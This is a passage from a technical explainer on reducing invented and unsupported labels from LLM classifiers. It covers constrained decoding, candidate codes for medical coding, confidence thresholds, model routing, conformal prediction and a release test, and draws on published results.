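Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing an invalid label. A program stores the permitted labels as a tree that branches wherever two labels differ. At each step, it looks up the tokens that can continue a permitted label, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and divides the remaining probabilities by their total. In the earlier "shipping" example, blocking "issue" leaves a total of 0.6, so "delay" and "cost" rise from 0.3 to 0.5 each. The label will be valid, but if the buyer is complaining about a crushed box, both remaining labels are wrong. A program could have caught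 the invalid label that the constraint blocked, but it can't catch the unsupported label that replaces it.

Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, ran six models on four classification tasks with and without such a constraint, using the same prompts. The models were not fine-tuned for the tasks. The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B when it reasoned before answering. The shares of unsupported and invalid labels were calculated from the published accuracy and validity figures.

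| Task | Correct, free → constrained | Unsupported, free → constrained | Invalid, free → constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 37.9% → 63.1% | 20.4% → 36.9% | 41.7% → 0% |
| MASSIVE | 74.9% → 76.1% | 22.3% → 23.9% | 2.8% → 0% |
| Banking77 | 37.6% → 61.0% | 31.6% → 39.0% | 30.8% → 0% |
| CLINC150 | 61.0% → 73.8% | 18.6% → 26.2% | 20.4% → 0% |

The constraint raised both accuracy and the number of unsupported labels on all four tasks. For every 100 messages in Banking77, it produced about 31 fewer invalid labels, 23 more correct labels and 7 more unsupported ones. That is a good exchange if the alternative is to use or discard the invalid labels. If a person would otherwise have handled the 31 messages with invalid labels, the constraint saves work but lets more wrong labels through.

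Constrained output gave the highest accuracy in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and task, while free output was at least 95% valid in only 8. But the count of 21 uses the better of two prompting styles, so it leaves out some cases where the constraint lowered accuracy. For example, when Qwen3 8B answered CLINC150 without reasoning first, the constraint cut its accuracy from 72.4% to 63.0%.

The models used greedy decoding, so when a free model writes exactly the correct label, the constrained model writes it too, because each token in it is permitted and already the most probable. The lost points therefore almost certainly come from answers that were not exact labels but that the scoring program could still mark correct. For example, a free model may begin with "Answer:", which the constraint forbids.

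In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) saw models add such openings, along with bullet points and other formatting, when their output was unconstrained. They tested eleven models, without fine-tuning them, on five tasks with 3 to 151 labels. Average accuracy, excluding the two smallest models, was 72.3% with constrained decoding and 72.4% without it.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a similar result for sampled answers. If the prompt and the expected format stay the same and the correct label is permitted, its probability under the constraint is

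P(correct label) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × …)

where each Z is the permitted share of the probability at one step of writing that label. No Z is greater than 1, so the probability cannot fall. In their experiments, mainly on reasoning tasks, ruling out impossible answers improved results by up to 17.4%. An earlier study, *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), had found that strict formats made reasoning worse but often matched or improved accuracy in classification. Nguyen and colleagues trace the losses in reasoning to differences in prompts and formats.

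The condition that the correct label is permitted fails for out-of-scope inputs unless the list includes "unknown".

Constrained decoding should have little effect on a fine-tuned classifier. eBay's largest model invented labels for only 0.26% of messages, so with greedy decoding, a constraint could have raised its accuracy by at most 0.26 percentage points.

### Choosing badly among valid labels

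When a model gives invalid labels a lot of probability, step-by-step blocking can make it choose poorly among the valid ones. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopper who wants soccer shoes from a shop that stocks only soccer gloves, used soccer shoes and used shirts. The model gives "used soccer shoes" a probability of 0.324 and "soccer gloves" only 0.06. But it gives "soccer" a probability of 0.6 as the first word, mostly because of the unavailable "soccer shoes". After "soccer", the only permitted next word is "gloves", so constrained decoding recommends the gloves with a probability of 0.6 and the used shoes with a probability of 0.36.

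Ye and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this distortion grows at least in proportion to ln(1/(1 − b)), where b is the total probability of invalid outputs. The expression is 0.51 when b is 40% and about 0.003 when b is 0.3%, which is another reason to expect little trouble after successful fine-tuning.

Their remedy is to accept each constrained answer with a probability equal to the product of its Z values, and otherwise to try again. In the example, the product is 0.1 for the gloves and 0.9 for the used shoes. The chance of producing and accepting the gloves is therefore 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and for the used shoes it is 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.324. This restores the model's original preference for the used shoes. With only a hundred or so labels, a program can instead compute the probability of each whole label and choose the highest.

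Some commercial interfaces cannot handle long lists of permitted values. Xu and Bouyarmane report that early in 2026 OpenAI's interface accepted at most 1,000 values and Google's failed at about 120. The American version of ICD-10 has 74,719 codes. Xu and Bouyarmane's own program prepared a list of 100,000 values in 67 milliseconds, so the limit comes from the software, not the method. A developer who runs the model in-house can constrain it to a whole medical catalogue, but the constraint does not ensure that the model chooses the right code.

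### Numbers in place of names

Numeric labels might reduce invention because a model that writes "17" instead of "shipping-delay" has no words to recombine, although it could still write a number that is not on the list. He and colleagues tested both forms on seven datasets. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on worded labels, numeric labels gave higher accuracy on four datasets and lower accuracy on three. Six of the differences were about 1.1 points or less. The exception was a dataset where the model judged how well a passage matched a search, on which worded labels scored 3.0 points higher.

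Changing the prompt after training mattered far more. On a task of classifying edits to scientific papers, the model trained on numeric labels was 83.2% accurate with the numeric prompt. When He and colleagues gave it a prompt asking for worded labels, every output still had a permitted form, but only 10.7% were correct. The original model had scored 55.0%. In the reverse case, a model trained on worded labels received the numeric prompt, and none of its outputs were valid. Checking for permitted labels would catch this second failure but not the first.

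When Cook and Song replaced labels with single-token identifiers, accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points on average in models without fine-tuning. In *Lost in Space* (2025), by contrast, four families of models classified most accurately when they answered in numbers. The better form seems to depend on the model and the task, so a developer has to test both labels and identifiers.

None of these restrictions prevents a fabricated explanation. The surest way to prevent one is to stop asking for explanations, possibly without losing accuracy. On the task of classifying edits, He and colleagues' best model scored 85.9% when it answered directly and 85.6% when it gave a reason first. Without an explanation, however, a reviewer has less information for judging the answer.

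### Giving the model candidate codes

A developer can put likely labels in the prompt instead of restricting the output. *Large language models as medical code selectors* tests this on 437 short clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese. For each one, a search engine retrieved 10 to 200 candidates, with their codes, from 73,563 medical terms. The model could choose one code or leave the answer empty.

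GPT-4o's F1 was 0.43 without the candidates and at most about 0.74 with them. Most of the credit belongs to the search engine, because taking its first result every time scored 0.80. Of the 33 models, 28 beat that figure, and the best reached 0.87. Invented codes almost disappeared, but unsupported ones remained:

| What was wrong | Share of wrong codes |
|---|---|
| A correct code was in the list, but the model chose another | 49% |
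| The expression was too vague for any code, but the model chose one | 35% |
| A correct code existed, but the search had missed it | 16% |

The models should therefore have left the answer empty in about half of these cases. The prompt explicitly allowed this, but they rarely did it. Combining candidates with constrained decoding would have the same weakness. The top ten search results contained no correct code for 16% of the expressions, so a system that had to choose one of the ten would get those wrong.

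Two studies of brain surgery reports show what else a prompt can include. In *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports* (Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o read reports of operations on meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain, and listed the German billing codes for the procedures. Although the model had the official catalogue, it sometimes invented codes, such as "5-830.4" for stopping bleeding with an electric current. It also misused real codes, often adding the one for a skull repair when a report described putting back the piece of skull that the surgeon had removed.

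Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, then gave GPT-5 different kinds of help with 100 reports. They counted both invented and misused codes as hallucinations. The last column is the difference between their totals for mistakes and hallucinations.

| Material added to the prompt | Reports coded correctly | Hallucinations | Other mistakes |
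|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 105 | 27 |
| Official catalogue | 44 | 51 | 27 |
| Rules for the commonest codes | 79 | 8 | 13 |
| Phrases from past reports, with their codes | 70 | 2 | 33 |
| All three | 86 | 6 | 8 |

The catalogue halved the number of hallucinations but did not increase the number of correctly coded reports, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed its effect. The catalogue is a 662-page list of codes with little guidance on when to use each one. The rules and example phrases supplied that guidance and worked much better, even without the catalogue.

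GPT-5 produced an average of 18.8 invented and 15.6 misused codes per 100 reports across the five versions. The invented codes came from about 6 reports and the misused ones from 13. A single failed report can contain several invented codes, so counting affected reports as well as codes is useful.

Neither study tests fine-tuning. The 2025 study found hallucinations in 7% of cases with CodeMedic, a customised version of ChatGPT, and in 15% with GPT-4o. Lehmann and colleagues describe CodeMedic as fine-tuned, but people normally customise ChatGPT by adding instructions and files, which leaves the weights unchanged. The study also did not compare CodeMedic with an earlier version.

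### From token probabilities to a threshold

Restrictions and candidates still leave labels that are valid but wrong. To withhold some of these, the system needs a confidence score for each label. A classification head already has one. For a generative classifier, a program can multiply the probabilities of a label's tokens to get P(label), then divide by the total for all permitted labels:

confidence = P(label) ÷ total P of all permitted labels

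Suppose the model gives a message a probability of 0.2 for "refund-request" and 0.8 for starting with "shipping", with the same three endings as before. "Shipping-delay" and "shipping-cost" then have a probability of 0.24 each, and the invalid "shipping-issue" has 0.32. The permitted labels total 0.68, so dividing by that total gives a confidence of about 0.35 for each valid shipping label and 0.29 for "refund-request". If the program instead renormalises at every step, as constrained decoding does, the confidences are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. By either method, the top confidence is below 0.5, so the chosen label is probably wrong. The 0.32 on the invalid label is also a warning sign, and a developer can record it before discarding the token.

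Cook and Song compared several sources of confidence on AUROC, the ranking measure used earlier, and on calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Source of confidence | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the whole label | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, and reading the probability | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| A percentage that the model writes after the label | 0.658 | 0.212 |
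| A phrase such as "very confident" after the label | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.569 | 0.254 |

Token probabilities ranked the answers best, although the phrases matched the models' real accuracy more closely. Ranking matters more here because a score that is always too high can still work well if the developer chooses the threshold from real results. These models were not fine-tuned, but question-answering experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that such scores remain useful after fine-tuning.

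Tasks with several labels per input need a different calculation. Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe content, might write "S1, S3" to name two categories of harm. Suppose it writes "S1, S3" with a probability of 0.5, "S3" alone with 0.3 and "S1" alone with 0.2. Once it has written S1, the probability that S3 follows is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. The probability that S3 appears anywhere is 0.8, which is a better measure of confidence in that category. In *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, adding up the probabilities of the possible outputs that contain a category raised AUROC for Llama Guard 3 from 0.777 to 0.906 on artificial examples, and from 0.640 to 0.805 on a public dataset. AUROC here measures how well the score separates categories that apply from those that don't. The method is slower because it explores many possible outputs.

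The developer then chooses a threshold using labelled examples that played no part in training. The program sorts them by confidence and calculates coverage and error at each possible threshold, as in this invented example with 1,000 messages:

| Threshold | Answered (coverage) | Wrong | Error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 (100%) | 220 | 22.0% |
| 0.5 | 880 (88%) | 130 | 14.8% |
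| 0.7 | 700 (70%) | 56 | 8.0% |
| 0.9 | 450 (45%) | 14 | 3.1% |

A shop might accept the threshold of 0.5, while a hospital might prefer 0.9 and have people code the other 55%. The 3.1% error rate is based on only 14 mistakes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 5%. It may also be too low if the developer chose the threshold because it worked well on these examples, so a fair estimate needs a second set of examples.

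A threshold removes unsupported labels only if the model is less confident in them. It does not remove the label when the model classifies a weather report as a refund request with 99% confidence. It also removes correct labels, including 344 at a threshold of 0.9 in the table.

He et al. tried adding uncertainty to the training data by relabelling up to 10% of the examples as "Uncertain", choosing ones that two earlier models had both got wrong. On the task of classifying edits, accuracy with the plain prompt rose from 82.7% to 85.1%, but results on other datasets were mixed. Because they blocked the "Uncertain" label during testing, the experiment does not show whether the model would have used it well.

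### Sending doubtful requests to a second model

A system can send uncertain cases to a larger model before it involves a person. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, tested this for intent detection. A small model with a classification head labels every request, and a separate score measures how poorly the request matches the training data. Requests that score above a threshold go to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which receives descriptions of the small model's three best guesses and either chooses one or answers "out of scope".

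To teach Llama when to reject a request, Zaera and colleagues paired ordinary requests with three wrong intents and used "out of scope" as the correct answer. This method doesn't require collecting real out-of-scope requests, and its examples are natural sentences, unlike the garbled ones Arora and colleagues used.

They also tested Llama before and after this training, with every request going to it. The table shows the results for 6,492 real requests to a commercial system with 42 intents:

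| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope requests labelled correctly | 76.8% | 85.6% |
| Out-of-scope requests detected | 40.3% | 69.8% |
| Rejected requests that really were out of scope | 51.4% | 50.8% |

In this test, fine-tuning made a generative classifier more accurate and less likely to label requests that it should reject. This is a counterexample to the pattern of accuracy and fabrication rising together, and the obvious difference is that half of the training examples taught the model to reject. However, about half of the rejected requests were in scope, so people would have had to deal with many requests that the system could have handled. On three public datasets, accuracy on in-scope requests also fell by 0.2, 5.2 and 6.3 points.

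Routing also misses some out-of-scope requests. Between 70% and 98% of them reached Llama, depending on the dataset and the threshold. The small model labelled the rest, and all of those labels were unsupported because it had no way to reject a request. A lower threshold catches more out-of-scope requests but also sends more ordinary requests to Llama, which is slower.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

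A threshold chosen by inspection comes with no promise about future errors. **Conformal prediction** offers one by returning a set of labels instead of a single label. *SAFER* (2025) gives the standard procedure for classification. The developer takes n labelled examples from outside the training data and gives each the score

score = 1 − (probability of the correct label)

When the n scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

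With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.75, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.25. A message with probabilities of 0.60 for refunds and 0.40 for shipping gets both labels, so a person should decide. If the probabilities were 0.90 for refunds and 0.10 for shipping, the set would contain only refunds, and the system could use that label.

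The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions, so it has at least a 90% chance of being in the first 90 (*Prune 'n Predict*, 2025). The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model will produce large sets.

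*Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports a test on multiple-choice questions, a task close to classification. Half of the questions were used to set the cut-off and the other half for testing, and the error rate stayed within the target. The answer sets grew as the target became stricter and were smaller for better models.

The guarantee holds only if the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new product, a revised list of codes or a different mix of customers can break this condition. Out-of-scope inputs break it too, unless the examples used to set the cut-off include them and "unknown" is one of the labels. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets an empty set as a sign that an input is too unusual for any class. An empty set cannot be the only safeguard, though, because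 the misjudged weather report would get a set containing only the refunds label.

The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. Suppose half of 1,000 sets contain one label and the other half contain several. If all 100 permitted errors fall among the single-label sets, one in five of the labels that the system uses automatically will be wrong, even though the guarantee holds. Rare classes can have high error rates for the same reason. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) describes a version that gives each class its own cut-off and its own guarantee. At a 10% error rate, this takes at least nine examples of every class. With fewer, the guarantee holds only if every set includes that class, and many medical codes are too rare to avoid this.

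### A release test

Before releasing a fine-tuned classifier, a developer can run it and the original model on the same inputs to look for fabrication that an accuracy score would miss. Each model should use its intended prompt. For the fine-tuned model, this needs to be the exact deployment prompt, because the wrong one can ruin its accuracy without producing any invalid labels.

| Test material | What to count |
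|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs, including rare labels | Correct, unsupported, invalid and withheld labels |
| Out-of-scope inputs, some of them close to a real category | Inputs that receive a label anyway |
| Inputs from classes withheld from training | Inputs that receive one of the remaining labels |
| Explanations for a sample of labels | Quotations absent from the input, and false or irrelevant reasons |
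| Facts or codes that the original model knew | Answers that changed from right to wrong |

For the withheld-class test, the developer trains a second copy of the model without, say, 10 of the 112 topics, removes those topics from its permitted list, and tests it on messages about them. The correct response is "unknown". This is a harder test than giving the model a weather report because the messages resemble ordinary ones. It evaluates the training method, not the model to be deployed, which was trained on all 112 topics.

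The developer should run the test once without constrained decoding or a repair program, to count the invalid labels these safeguards would hide, and again with them. The test also needs enough inputs to detect rare errors. At eBay's rate of 0.26%, a test on 1,000 messages would have about an 8% chance of finding no invented labels. Even with no invalid labels among 3,000 outputs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.1%.

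Totals alone can conceal the cause of a problem, so it helps to record how each input changed. This table shows one way in which the invented classifier from the start could have reached its totals:

| Before ↓ / After → | Correct | Unsupported | Invalid | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (620) | 570 | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Unsupported (130) | 60 | 65 | 5 | 0 |
| Invalid (10) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
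| Withheld (240) | 145 | 77 | 10 | 8 |

The fine-tuned model fabricates 210 labels. Of these, 87 are for inputs that the original model left unlabelled, and a confidence threshold may remove many of them. Another 48 replace labels that used to be correct, which suggests forgetting or some other damage, so changing the training is more likely to help than a threshold. The developer can separate the two problems further by using a threshold to compare the models at equal coverage, as described earlier.

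Explanations need their own check. A program can confirm that each quotation appears in the input, but a person has to judge whether the quotation supports the label. Doi and colleagues' word-blanking test can help show whether the stated reason affected the label.

The developer should set the limits for each count before seeing the results, based on how much harm each kind of error would do. Otherwise the developer may be tempted to excuse a rise in unsupported labels because accuracy went up.

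After release, a program can track the rate of invalid labels, the share of labels withheld, how much probability constrained decoding blocks, and how often each label appears. A sudden change in any of these may mean that the inputs have changed or that someone has edited the prompt. Unsupported labels are harder to monitor, because a person has to read the text to find them. Reviewers cannot rely only on the cases the system passes to them, because it did not label those. They also need a random sample of the labels it issued with high confidence, along with the explanations. If they check 300 labels and find 30 wrong, the error rate is probably between 7% and 14%.

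The permitted list can go out of date. The German catalogue of procedure codes changes every year, and a model trained on last year's edition may still write codes that no longer exist. A check against the new list will catch those codes, but not codes whose meaning has changed while their number stayed the same.
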